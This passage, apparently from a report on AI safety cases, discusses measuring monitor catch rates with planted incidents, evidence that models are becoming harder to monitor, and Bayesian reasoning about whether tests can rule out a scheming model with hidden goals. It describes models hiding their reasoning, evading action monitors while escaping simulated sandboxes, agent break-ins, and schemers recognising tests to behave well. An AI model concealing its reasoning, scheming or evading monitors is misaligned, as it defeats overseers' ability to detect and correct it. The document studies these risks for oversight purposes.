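The company can measure a monitor's catch rate by planting incidents. Out of 20, the good monitor would catch 18 on average and the poor one 4, so an afternoon's test could tell them apart. If a monitor catches 29 planted incidents out of 29, the company can say with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of incidents of that kind. This takes far less testing than measuring the rate of rare catastrophes directly. The bridge condition is that the planted incidents resemble real ones, which is difficult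 to ensure. A monitor might catch every clumsy break-in that the testers invent and still miss an agent that is trying not to be noticed.

The company also has to count activity that the monitor doesn't cover. If the monitor covers 80% of agents and catches 90% of the incidents among them, its overall sensitivity is 72% when incidents are spread evenly across agents, and lower if agents misbehave more when unmonitored. Such gaps do occur. Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed a fourth incident, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses a case where agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored.

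Anthropic's August report has a section on the results of its monitor evaluations. These results are the right kind of evidence, and METR's doubts about the monitoring are a reason to publish more of them, especially the cases the monitors missed.

### Models are becoming harder to monitor

Even a well-measured sensitivity applies only to the model the company tested. Developers often have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions and its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, drew on 25 expert interviews and a literature review to warn that such oversight could get worse. AISI then used its tests of new models to track the properties that monitoring depends on. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these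 properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Monitors that see only actions have also become less reliable at catching recent models that testers told to escape weak simulated sandboxes. AISI does not think other methods can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

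Models may get better at reasoning without writing it down as their general ability grows. If so, developers cannot expect the problem to go away as models improve.

None of these results gives the sensitivity of a particular company's monitor. A monitor can also improve while models become harder to read, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood. But the trend is a strong reason to repeat the test with planted incidents for every new model. Otherwise, a drop in the monitor's sensitivity could be mistaken for a drop in incidents. If a new model causes 20 incidents a quarter instead of 10, but the monitor's sensitivity falls from 90% to 20%, the number of reports drops from 9 to 4.

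As models become more capable, the argument from limited capability gets weaker, and the monitoring that was supposed to replace it may get weaker too. In the earlier example, if the chance that safeguards fail also rose from 50% to 80%, the risk from the next model would be 4% instead of 2.5%.

### Hidden goals and prior belief

Monitoring checks what a model does. A claim that the model has no hidden goals is harder to test this way, because a scheming model that is waiting for a better opportunity could produce the same log as a harmless one for months. People who read that log will come away with nearly the beliefs they started with. By contrast, people who disagree about a driverless car's crash rate will come to agree as the miles accumulate, because different crash rates lead to different numbers of crashes.

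Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, estimated in 2025 how much evidence it would take to lower a 3% chance of scheming to a 0.25% risk. If both figures are probabilities that the model schemes, the odds of scheming have to fall by a factor of about 12, from 3:97 to 0.25:99.75. By Bayes' rule, the evidence must be about 12 times as likely from a harmless model as from a scheming one. If a harmless model always passes the developer's tests, a scheming model must have no more than an 8% chance of passing all of them.

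The result depends heavily on the 3%.

| Initial belief that the model schemes | Belief after evidence with a factor of 12 | Factor needed to reach 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.02% | 1.2 |
| 3% | 0.25% | 12 |
| 30% | 3.4% | 171 |

Someone with a prior of 0.3% needs almost no evidence, while someone with a prior of 30% should still be worried after seeing evidence that would satisfy Greenblatt's example. Both have done the arithmetic correctly. There is no record of past schemers from which to calculate the right prior, and the usual arguments about it concern how training shapes goals. A safety case should therefore state its prior and its factor separately, so that readers can substitute their own prior.

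Those who think such evidence can accumulate point out that a factor of 12 is not very large. Passing four independent tests that would each catch a scheming model half the time gives a factor of 16. Evaluators could also combine evidence from tests of behaviour, examinations of the model's internal workings and studies of how its training rewarded it.

Researchers can also measure how often tests miss a schemer by building models with hidden goals and asking investigators to find them. If the investigators caught 36 out of 36, the developer could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 8% of such models would go undetected. In February, Anthropic made a related argument that coherently or subtly misaligned models are difficult to produce for research, which is a reason to expect few of them to arise by accident. This is some evidence, although researchers have tried for much less time and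 with much less computing power than companies use for ordinary training.

The main objection is that the tests may all miss a scheming model for the same reason. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a scheming model would recognise every test of a certain kind and behave well throughout. Passing any number of those tests can then lower the odds that the model is scheming by a factor of at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, so a prior of 3% can't fall below about 0.9%. Models with goals planted by researchers may also be easier to catch than models whose goals arose during training. More tests of the same kind don't help with either problem, but a method that works even when the model knows it is being tested could.

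Cotra accepts that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. She thinks outside investigators should respond by producing new evidence, as scientists do. They would form hypotheses about the risk, find creative ways to test them and publish as much of the data as possible. Other researchers could then repeat the work or draw different conclusions.

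Commercial secrecy limits how much of a review like this readers can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement about what it means.
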